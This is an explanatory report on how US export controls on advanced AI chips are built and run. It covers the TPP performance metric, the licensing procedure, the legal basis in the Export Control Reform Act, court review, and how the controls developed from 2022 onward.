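# US export controls on AI chips: governing AI by executive rule without new statutes

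## What are the AI chip controls, and who runs them?

The US AI chip controls are export rules that restrict which countries and companies may obtain the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence. The Commerce Department issued the first of them in October 2022, mainly to target China, and has revised them repeatedly since. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. It writes and enforces export rules for goods that have both civilian and military uses. A company needs a license, meaning government permission for that transaction, to send a controlled chip to a restricted destination or buyer.

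BIS bases the controls on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), a general export law, rather than on a statute written for AI chips. It changes the policy by amending its regulations, writing privately to individual companies, or granting and refusing licenses. This approach raises three questions: what legal power the government is using, how stable the policy is when officials can undo a rule about as fast as they can issue one, and whether the controls constrain only developers abroad or also frontier developers in the United States (the companies training models at or near the highest current capability).

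### Why chips are a point of control

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which developers split among thousands of chips working at once. Meta, for example, reported in 2024 that it had trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Serving a finished model to millions of users also takes large numbers of these chips.

Chips are easier to stop at a border than the other ingredients of AI because they are physical objects. Somebody has to manufacture, sell and ship each chip, and it can be in only one data center at a time. By contrast, research papers circulate freely, engineers change employers and countries, and anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can copy them at almost no cost.

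AI chips also come from only a few companies. Nvidia designs most of those on the open market, and AMD is its nearest American competitor. Both depend on TSMC in Taiwan to make their most advanced designs, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. American software and machinery are used at many stages of this supply chain. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS judged it "extremely challenging" to make chips above the controlled speeds without US technology, software and tools. This dependence lets Washington regulate chips made in Taiwan through foreign direct product rules, which extend US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment.

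The official reason for using this leverage is military. BIS argued that large AI models could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, and could make military decisions faster and more accurate. This is a case about what chips could make possible. BIS does not have to trace a particular chip to a particular weapon before it controls the whole class. (Official documents now call the same technology "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI, because a presidential order changed the term.)

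### How BIS measures a chip

BIS publishes its rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Part of the EAR is the Commerce Control List, a catalog of goods, software and technology in which each entry has a code and a set of reasons for control. The entry for AI chips is 3A090. It also covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory already mentioned, but its main test is a measure of processor speed called total processing performance, or TPP:

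TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. Manufacturers' datasheets conventionally count each of these as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, TPP is the advertised speed times the number of bits in the numbers being multiplied. In BIS's example, a chip that reaches 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800. A chip that reaches 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP. Many chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so without this weighting the same chip could fall above or below a speed limit depending on the length of the numbers used.

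If a chip works at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest resulting TPP. It also uses the chip's "dense" speed, which excludes any gain from skipping zeros. Some chips can skip zeros in suitably prepared data, which doubles the speed on the datasheet. Nvidia advertises the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with zero-skipping, but its dense speed is 1,979 trillion, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

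The table applies the formula to four chips, using the makers' figures for dense 8-bit speed. The figures for the H20, a chip Nvidia built for the Chinese market, come from the trade press instead. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
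| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

A TPP of 4,800 puts a data-center chip in the upper tier of 3A090, so three of the four chips are well inside that tier. Slower chips can also fall under the entry if they pack enough performance into each square millimeter of silicon, since a buyer could otherwise use many small chips in place of one big one. The H20 meets neither test. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes it as specially designed to meet the US limits, which fits its TPP, 32 points below the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins for a chip of its density. Sales of the H20 were still halted for three months in 2025.

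TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, which is shown in the last column. The H20 has about a seventh of the H200's TPP but five-sixths of its memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a large model can answer users' questions. BIS has since begun to use both measures. Its January 2026 licensing policy for China, published in the government's official journal, the Federal Register (2026), applies to chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and MI325X, which BIS names as examples, are below both limits, though the MI325X's TPP is within half of one percent of the limit. The B200 exceeds both.

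### Three ways to move a chip

The EAR regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person on US soil. Under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, a reexport is chiefly a shipment from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. An American item stays under the EAR no matter how many times its owners resell it.

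Whether a shipment counts as an export or a reexport can decide whether BIS approves it. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS reviews applications to export H200 chips from the United States to buyers in China case by case, judging each on its facts. Sending the same chips to China from a warehouse in Singapore is a reexport, and BIS applies a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve.

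An in-country transfer can happen without the chips moving. Suppose a data center in Malaysia buys chips to serve local firms and later rents most of them over the internet to a company in Beijing. The Beijing company now has remote access, meaning it uses the chips over a network without owning or importing them. Since November 2026, BIS has treated such a change in use as a transfer that needs a license once the volume of computing is large enough.

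### One sale, step by step

Imagine that an American company wants to ship 10,000 H200 chips to a cloud-computing firm in Shanghai.

The seller first classifies the product. If it is unsure, it can ask BIS, which is supposed to answer within 14 days. Most ordinary consumer goods are not on the Commerce Control List and seldom need a license, but the H200, with a TPP of 15,832, falls under 3A090. Classification is harder for a factory that makes chips to somebody else's design, because it may not know how fast the finished product will run. BIS therefore requires the factory to presume that an advanced processor falls under 3A090 until it has contrary evidence of a kind BIS specifies, such as a datasheet from a designer BIS has approved.

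Whether a chip needs a license also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* of the EAR. Country Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, notes that China here includes Hong Kong; the regulations name Macau separately. Shipping an H200 to Shanghai needs a license for this reason alone, as does shipping one to countries in groups D:1 and D:4. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that buyers there would divert chips. American-owned companies in those five countries can avoid the requirement if the seller files reports.

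The seller then checks who is buying and for what use. The Entity List names foreign companies and organizations, and sellers usually need a license to send them anything under the EAR, including goods that otherwise wouldn't require one. Several agencies vote on additions, and a dissenting agency can appeal as far as the President, according to the regulations as reproduced on the reference site CustomsMobile. For AI chips, the parent company's nationality also matters, so the Paris subsidiary of a company headquartered in Beijing is treated like a buyer in a D:5 country. Separate restrictions apply to military uses and to data centers abroad that supply D:5 companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing, the combined performance of about 760 H200s.

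Some transactions qualify for a license exception, a standing permission that makes an application unnecessary. The one that might cover a sale to China is for upper-tier chips not designed or marketed for data centers, so it excludes the H200, a data-center chip. The seller must therefore apply through an online system, attach a purchase order, and state the total TPP, here 158,320,000. If BIS approves, it generally licenses no more than the quantity on the order, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*.

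To get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, the seller must also meet certification requirements set out in the Federal Register. It must show that US customers will not wait longer for their own chips, and that the total computing power of this model sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what the seller has shipped to US customers. To export our 10,000 chips, the seller would need to have already delivered at least 20,000 of the same model to US customers. The seller must also describe how the Shanghai firm screens its customers, and list any intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment, so H200s bound for China under this policy must first travel there from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them.

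BIS then has nine days to check the file and, unless it decides the case itself, pass it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State may all review applications. If they disagree, the dispute climbs a ladder laid down in BIS's *Part 750*:

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed |
|---|---|---:|
| Initial processing | BIS | 9 |
| Agency review | Each agency makes a recommendation | 30 |
| Operating Committee | The chair | 14, plus 5 to appeal |
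| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11, plus 5 to appeal |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote; the Commerce Secretary chairs | 11, plus 5 to appeal |

The periods add up to 90 days, the deadline for settling an application or sending it to the President. Cases can last much longer, because the clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant's answers, checks on the buyer abroad or seeks assurances from a foreign government. An agency that misses its 30-day deadline is treated as having no objection. An agency that wants an application refused must cite grounds in the statute and regulations. Taking the dispute past the Operating Committee requires the signature of a presidential appointee, and then of the head of the agency.

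Outsiders can see little of this. A former chair of the Operating Committee, writing for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, acknowledged that the closed-door process does not help companies decide which deals to pursue, even when the parties or uses resemble those in an earlier case.

If BIS plans to deny a license application, it sends the company a notice of intent to deny with its reasons. The company has 20 days to reply, and the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice unless BIS decides otherwise. An approved license covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. It is void if the applicant made a false statement, and BIS can revoke it without notice. License conditions bind the buyer as well as the seller. Under the January 2026 policy, for example, a Chinese cloud firm needs BIS's agreement before it can pass the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user the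 applicant did not disclose.

A license permits a sale but does not guarantee it. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that, between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips bound for China. The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they show what the government was willing to allow, not what reached Chinese data centers. All four Chinese companies the committee singled out were on a Pentagon list of alleged military-backed firms, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story. Being on that list, which is separate from the Entity List, does not by itself block a license.

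### Who is in charge

BIS signs the rules and issues the licenses, but other agencies have always had a role. ECRA's section on administration (GovInfo, *§ 4814. Administration of export controls*) directs the President to rely on the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence, and the heads of other agencies "as appropriate". The committees in the table are older than the statute; President Clinton set up the lower two by executive order in 1995.

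Cooperation among these agencies is imperfect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, urged BIS to give the reviewing agencies all relevant information and to consult them before changing a license's conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*. An agency may agree to a sale only because the license includes a certain condition, so BIS can undo that agreement if it changes the condition without consulting the agency.

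The power to write rules can also shift without a change in the law. When BIS released its remote-access rule in November 2026, its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's foreign-policy staff. ECRA's list of responsible officials does not name the Treasury Secretary. BIS still issued the rule under its own authority, as an amendment to its regulations, and the rule took effect on the day of publication.

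## Which law lets the Commerce Department do this?

President Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the law behind the chip controls, on August 13, 2018, as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense bill to which Congress often attaches other measures. Lawyers cite ECRA by its own section numbers or by those of the US Code, so section 1753 of the act is also 50 U.S.C. 4812.

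### From emergency orders to a permanent statute

For 17 years before the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), US export controls rested on emergency powers. The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed on August 20, 2001. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) recounts that the President had signed an order three days earlier to keep the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That law lets a President regulate trade and finance after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. Presidents renewed the emergency every year, though most of the licensing it supported was routine.

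The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gave the controls a permanent legal basis. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, an account from the time by the law firm Akin Gump, lists concern about the release of critical technologies as one of the main motives for the law. ECRA's definition of "dual-use" goods covers those that have civilian uses as well as military, terrorist or law-enforcement ones.

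### What Congress wrote

ECRA, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), opens with eleven paragraphs of policy (section 1752). The government is to use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the economy, and only as far as necessary. The main permitted aim is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US security. Later paragraphs add other goals, such as preserving American military superiority, protecting human rights and keeping US companies globally competitive. They also include a warning that controls the United States applies alone tend to be less effective when buyers can easily get the goods elsewhere.

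The eleventh paragraph lets officials use their powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the first ten. Taken literally, this is hard to satisfy, because the objectives can conflict. A rule that keeps chips from the Chinese military may also cost Nvidia revenue that would have paid for research. Congress did not say how officials should weigh the objectives against each other.

Under Section 1753, ECRA's central grant of power, the President "shall control" exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items (commodities, software or technology) subject to US jurisdiction, whether Americans or foreigners carry them out. The section also gives the President power over the activities of Americans, but only those related to six subjects, such as missiles and chemical weapons. Advanced chips are not one of the six. This is partly why lawyers dispute whether ECRA covers remote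 access to chips, which does not require any item to move.

Section 1754 divides this power into sixteen tasks for the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary must keep a list of controlled items and a list of dangerous foreign parties, require licenses, attach conditions to them and revoke them where appropriate. The Secretary must also set up a process for judging whether comparable foreign goods make a control ineffective. The last task, which has mattered a good deal in court, is a catch-all covering "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter" that no other law prohibits.

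Neither section names chips or artificial intelligence. Section 1758 of ECRA, on "emerging and foundational technologies", seems closest to the subject. It requires agencies to run a continuing process, with a period for public comment, to identify technologies essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. Once the agencies identify a technology, Commerce must at least require a license to export it to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China. The State Department must then propose the control to the international groups that coordinate export rules. If a group has not adopted it after three years, the agency in charge may decide whether national security still justifies the United States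 acting alone.

BIS cited sections 1753 and 1754 in the Federal Register for its January 2026 policy on the H200. Because it did not use section 1758, it avoided that section's duties to study the technology and hear from the public. In 2018, the law firm Akin Gump had told clients that industry comments would be "absolutely critical" to getting the new technology controls right.

### Rules without notice, comment or ordinary review

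Most federal agencies work under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers the important ones in a final rule, and waits at least 30 days before enforcing it. Anyone the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary, badly explained or beyond the agency's powers.

Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts functions exercised under the act's main part from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. A company facing a civil penalty still has the right to a hearing before the agency. The President must notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before amending the Export Administration Regulations, and explain the amendment's purpose. The law sets no minimum notice period and gives the committees no power to block the amendment.

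The exemption is older than ECRA, but the 1979 act softened it with a statement that section 1762 lacks. In that statement, preserved in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, Congress said it intended new controls to appear first as proposals, with a meaningful opportunity for comment, wherever practicable.

BIS relied on the exemption in section 1762 when it moved H200 exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It published the rule on January 15, 2026, and the rule took effect the same day. The official record of BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shows no deadline for comments before or after that date. Because of the exemption, BIS also did not have to separately analyze the effects on small businesses, which is required only when an agency has to publish a proposal.

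BIS had only to cite section 1762 to issue the chip rule without asking for comments. The Commerce Department had to make a formal finding of "good cause" under the APA to do the same for another rule, printed on the Federal Register page where the chip rule begins. That rule, about using official mail to help find missing children, deleted obsolete passages, including one that named a contact person who had since died.

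### Choosing an instrument

BIS can act through several kinds of document, and they differ mostly in who gets to see them and whom they bind.

| Instrument | When it takes effect | Who can read it | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rule | As soon as publication | Everyone | Anyone dealing in the item |
| Interim final rule | The same, with comments taken afterward | Everyone | Anyone dealing in the item |
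| Entity List addition | Usually on publication, after a vote among agencies | Everyone | Anyone supplying the named party |
| "Is informed" letter | On receipt | The recipient, unless it tells others | One company, for the exports described |
| Guidance | At once, but it creates no new legal duty | Usually everyone | Companies reading existing rules |
| Licensing policy | When BIS amends it; practice can shift sooner | Everyone can read the policy, but not individual decisions | License applicants |

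Another agency would need a special justification to issue an interim final rule, because such a rule binds people before they can comment. BIS needs none, so it uses the label mainly to show that it is willing to hear objections. In September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule as an interim final rule, extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* says the rule took effect on September 29, the day before the Federal Register published it. Six weeks later, under a trade deal with China, BIS issued a final rule suspending it for a year.

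Adding a party to the Entity List amends the EAR, so BIS also does this by rule. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added 32 parties in a single final rule. Unlike a change to 3A090, which affects many buyers of one kind of good, a listing can cut off a single buyer from a wide range of goods.

BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that certain exports now need a license. The legal basis is section 1754, which allows the Secretary to inform people of a license requirement "individually by specific notice". Nvidia received a letter about the H20 in April 2025, and investors learned of it from the company's securities filing. A letter is fast and can be precise, but a competitor selling a similar chip can keep shipping until it gets its own letter or BIS writes a general rule.

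Guidance explains how officials interpret the rules without changing them. An announcement that BIS will not enforce a rule does not withdraw it either. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), the agency's plan for 2026 still included formally withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025.

Changing the licensing policy is the subtlest of these methods. The H200 needed a license for export to China both before and after January 15, 2026, and BIS changed only how it reviews the applications.

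### How the rules reach a factory in Taiwan

BIS uses the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over chips that may never enter the United States, such as one that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Shanghai. *Out of Control* (Teter 2026) traces the rule to 1959, when it covered military goods made abroad with American technology, and divides it into three tests.

1. **Output.** What is the finished product? Under the version for advanced computing, it must be one of certain listed goods, such as a chip whose speed or density puts it in 3A090.
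2. **Input.** Did controlled US technology or software directly produce it? If not, did it come from a plant that is itself a product of such technology, or that has a major component that is?
3. **Destination.** Is it going to a country or company the rule covers?

The input test is easy to meet. A "major component" is any equipment essential to production, and BIS counts testing equipment. Suppose a Chinese company designs a fast AI chip without American help and orders it from a Taiwanese factory. If the factory tests the chips on a machine that is a direct product of controlled US technology, they meet the input test even though they contain no American parts. Their speed meets the output test, and their delivery to China meets the destination test. The factory then needs a US license to ship the chips to the company that designed them.

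BIS has a broader version, without the output test, for some companies on the Entity List. It first wrote this version with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in mind. According to Teter, the hard-drive maker Seagate had lawfully sent machines to its factories in Singapore and used them to coat the surfaces of hard drives. The drives needed no license for most buyers, but because controlled US technology had gone into making the machines, Seagate needed a license to sell the drives to Huawei. In 2023 Seagate settled for nearly $300 million, a record for a BIS penalty of its kind.

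The rule binds foreign companies too. BIS (2026) announced in June that Bosch, the German engineering company, would pay $36 million for sending Huawei and its affiliates about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and automotive software over four years. The sensors have many consumer uses.

### What a court can still review

Section 1762 blocks ordinary lawsuits under the APA, but a plaintiff can still argue that an agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its powers. The leading case on ECRA, the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), shows how narrow that claim is.

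Changji ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the US government says the authorities use Uyghurs for forced labor. Commerce put it on the Entity List in 2020 for taking part in such practices, which Changji denied. Changji argued that Congress had not allowed Commerce to list companies for human rights abuses, and on its face the argument was good. Section 1754 requires the Secretary to list foreign parties who are a threat "pursuant to" one paragraph of the policy statement. That paragraph covers weapons, terrorism, threatening military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure, and human rights appear in a different one.

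The court disagreed, relying on the catch-all. It reasoned that protecting human rights is among ECRA's purposes, so listing abusers helps carry out the act, and that nothing in the act forbids such listings. To win, Changji had to show that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory". The judges compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last throw in football. They said courts owe the executive extra deference on foreign policy and security, and declined to examine whether the facts supported the listing. They also doubted that BIS's failure to follow its own regulations could support an *ultra vires* claim.

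The court was ruling on a request for a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that Changji was unlikely to win. Teter found no other federal appeals court that had considered a similar claim. Still, a challenger to the chip controls would start from a weak position. The best argument would probably be that the government violated one of ECRA's flat prohibitions. Section 1756, for instance, provides that "no fee may be charged" for processing a license application, which bears on later deals in which companies agreed to pay the government a share of their China sales. An argument that BIS failed to give "full consideration" to the economy would be much less likely to succeed.

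In June 2024 the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Moloney thinks the decision could threaten BIS, since "national security" is a broad term, but expects courts to keep upholding the agency's judgments. *Changji* supports that forecast. The D.C. Circuit had treated *ultra vires* review as more favorable to the agency than Chevron was, so ending Chevron does not by itself make the test easier for a challenger.

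Courts can review an agency's decision more fully when Congress has not exempted it from the APA. The drone maker DJI challenged its inclusion on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which is governed by a different statute that lacks ECRA's exemption. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the company argued, among other things, that the Pentagon lacked evidence and had not adequately explained its decision. In August the D.C. Circuit upheld part of the lower court's judgment against DJI, reversed part and sent the case back. Changji could not get a similar review of the evidence for its own listing.

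Foreign governments have even fewer options. Teter points out that the United States no longer accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A country could complain to the World Trade Organization, where a panel held in 2019 that states must invoke national security in good faith and may not relabel trade interests as security interests. But the United States has blocked appointments to the organization's appeals body, which now has no judges, so a losing government can leave the case unresolved indefinitely by appealing.

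### What the public and Congress can see

Section 1761 of ECRA also requires BIS to keep license applications, its decisions on them and evidence from investigations confidential unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest.

Section 1762 does not exempt BIS from the Freedom of Information Act, so people can still request records and sue if BIS refuses. WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025) describes one such suit, over records on the listing of Yangtze Memory, a Chinese chipmaker. In October 2025 Judge John Bates declined to rule for BIS because it had not adequately shown why the documents could be withheld under ECRA or as classified information.

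Congress gave itself better access to licensing information. The chair or ranking minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can request it, so the minority party does not need the majority's help. The committee may not publish what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which released the records of chips approved for China, has this access.

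In 2025, the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* made some of this reporting automatic. It requires the Commerce Department to report yearly to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees on license applications involving certain buyers. The report must give the applicant, item, buyer, estimated value and decision for each application, but only the aggregate statistics are public. The committees could already have requested all of this information, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*.

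The report also has a sizable gap, because it covers buyers in D:5 countries only if BIS has put them on the Entity List or its separate list of military end users. It doesn't cover a large Chinese cloud company that is on neither list, even if the Pentagon has named it a Chinese military company.

### Did Congress mean to delegate this much?

ECRA's text gives BIS a strong case. Congress ordered the President to control exports and left the choice of goods to officials, so it is unsurprising that the law does not mention AI chips. Its policy statement calls for a system flexible enough to meet new threats. In 2018 Congress also kept the exemption from the APA and dropped the old preference for public comment. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* shows that the exemption, section 1762, was still in place in March 2026, after Congress had amended ECRA to add the yearly report. AI chips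 also easily fit the definition of dual-use goods, since the same H200 could run a shopping site or a weapons simulation.

Teter argues that BIS has nonetheless gone too far, chiefly with the Entity List version of the foreign direct product rule. Because that version has no output test, it could stop a French company from selling a robot vacuum cleaner to a listed Chinese business because of the low-grade chips inside. Congress asked for unilateral controls to be limited to protecting "specific" security and foreign policy interests, and she doubts that restricting vacuum cleaners does that. If BIS thought such goods were dangerous in themselves, it could put them on the Commerce Control List.

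This objection is much weaker against the main chip controls, which apply only above stated levels of performance. Even for the Entity List, BIS could answer that some buyers are dangerous enough to justify cutting off ordinary goods. Teter accepts that argument for a missile manufacturer but not for hundreds of commercial companies. She also shows that the Affiliates Rule is a crude way to decide which companies to restrict. It would cover a company half owned by a British investor and half by fifty listed firms with 1% each, but not one in which a single listed firm held 49% and no other shareholder held much.

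Teter reads ECRA's phrase "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" as assuming existing limits on jurisdiction, so that Congress gave BIS no new power over foreign goods. American courts also try to read unclear statutes in a way that avoids conflict with international law, which lets a country regulate foreigners abroad mainly to protect its security. But Congress knew of the foreign direct product rule when it passed ECRA, and it defined the EAR to include the regulations then in force, although the rule was then much narrower than the versions BIS has written since 2020. Even if Teter's reading is better, a challenger relying on it might lose, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Changji* that interpretive principles which settle close cases could not supply the clear prohibition a challenger needs.

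Using export controls as leverage in trade talks is harder to defend. The administration suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China halting its own limits on rare earth exports. Teter thinks this suggests officials never considered the rule necessary for security. Rare earths go into missiles and fighter jets, so the deal arguably served security too. But nearly any trade concession has some military value, and if that is enough to satisfy the statute, its security purpose does little to limit how the administration uses controls.

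How much that worries people depends partly on what they think judges do well. An older legal appendix from the National Academies argued that courts could review more export decisions without endangering security, as long as they avoided political questions. Moloney would let BIS keep making these judgments but require it to give listed companies factual reasons and cite the part of ECRA that each decision relies on.

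If a court read ECRA as permitting any control for any reason, it would face a constitutional question, because Congress may not delegate its lawmaking power without an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. Teter raises this argument but concedes that the test is easy to pass. ECRA's ten paragraphs of objectives would probably satisfy it, so any narrower limit would have to come from Congress, where bills are now pending.

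## How were the controls built up between 2022 and January 2025?

BIS built the chip controls over less than two and a half years, starting with private letters to two companies and ending with a rule for chip factories. Most steps responded to what companies had done, lawfully or not, under the previous one. The stated purpose shifted from keeping chips away from the Chinese and Russian militaries to limiting China's ability to train frontier AI models for any purpose.

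### The letters of August 2022

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to export two chips to China, Hong Kong or Russia. They were the A100, then its main chip for training AI, and the H100, its forthcoming successor. Nvidia disclosed this five days later in a securities filing, which is quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. The government's stated reason was the risk of military use or diversion, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Imposes New License Requirement For Future Export Of Some Chips* (2022). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had a regulation for that risk, and *Trade Matters* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, noted that BIS rarely used such letters. AMD faced a similar restriction, as McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia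 and AMD A.I. chip sales*.

The letter to Nvidia also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak speed and the speed of its connections to other chips, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. Nvidia said the requirement put about $400 million of expected quarterly sales at risk and might force it to move some operations out of China.

The government soon authorized the exports Nvidia needed to finish developing the H100 and let the company support American users of the A100 through March 1, 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*.

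### The rule of October 2022

Six weeks after the letters, BIS issued a general rule. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had previewed the new approach in a speech on September 16 (Covington, *US Imposes Additional Export Controls*, 2022). He said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals in the most important technologies, and that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible".

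BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the 3A090 entry for AI chips. A chip fell under it only if it passed both of these thresholds:

- **Speed:** trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more. BIS later refined this measure into TPP.
- **Interconnect:** the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions and leaving out memory.

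The interconnect test had a technical basis, since chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging results, and a slow link leaves them idle. The test also spared gaming hardware such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released the same month, which had a TPP of about 5,285 but no fast link to other cards.

BIS set both thresholds at about the level of the A100. That chip performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying by the bit length gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS applied a presumption of denial to most applications to send such chips to China.

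The rule also restricted some goods by use. A seller who knew that certain listed goods were going into a supercomputer in China needed a license, and could not use an exception that would normally cover them, such as the one for replacement parts. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 5,100 A100s would reach the 64-bit threshold.

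A similar control covered Chinese plants that made advanced chips. Sellers needed a license to supply these plants with any item under the EAR, even an ordinary one, if they knew it would be used to make the chips. BIS also added certain chipmaking machines to the control list. It chose not to use section 1758, ECRA's process for emerging technologies, because that would have required a public comment period and BIS considered the matter urgent.

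The limits on Americans needed a more elaborate legal argument, because ECRA lets the government control Americans' activities on only six subjects, and chipmaking is not one of them. BIS reasoned that advanced chips could contribute to some of the six, such as missiles and nuclear weapons, and that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it hard to tell which chips would. It therefore required a license for Americans to help Chinese plants make advanced chips, even when no US goods were involved. For example, an American engineer would need a license to service a Japanese machine in such a plant.

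BIS also extended its control over foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including supercomputing centers, universities and AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii. It justified the whole package by pointing to China's use of advanced computing for military planning, nuclear and hypersonic weapons design, and mass surveillance, and it presented AI mainly as a means to those ends.

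### The A800 and H800

The rule controlled only chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to get below just one. In November 2022 it confirmed that it was selling Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800's speed score was still 4,992, above the limit, but its link speed was a third below the threshold, so Nvidia could ship it to ordinary Chinese customers without a license.

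Nvidia did the same with the H100 in 2023. The resulting H800 had a link of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, but kept the H100's full speed on the low-precision numbers used in AI. Its TPP of 15,832 was more than three times the threshold.

The table compares these chips with the later H20. The fourth column gives each chip's density under the 2023 rule, TPP divided by the area of the silicon. That area is 826 square millimeters for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the other two.

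| Chip | TPP | Link (GB per second) | TPP per mm² | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Not controlled | Controlled |
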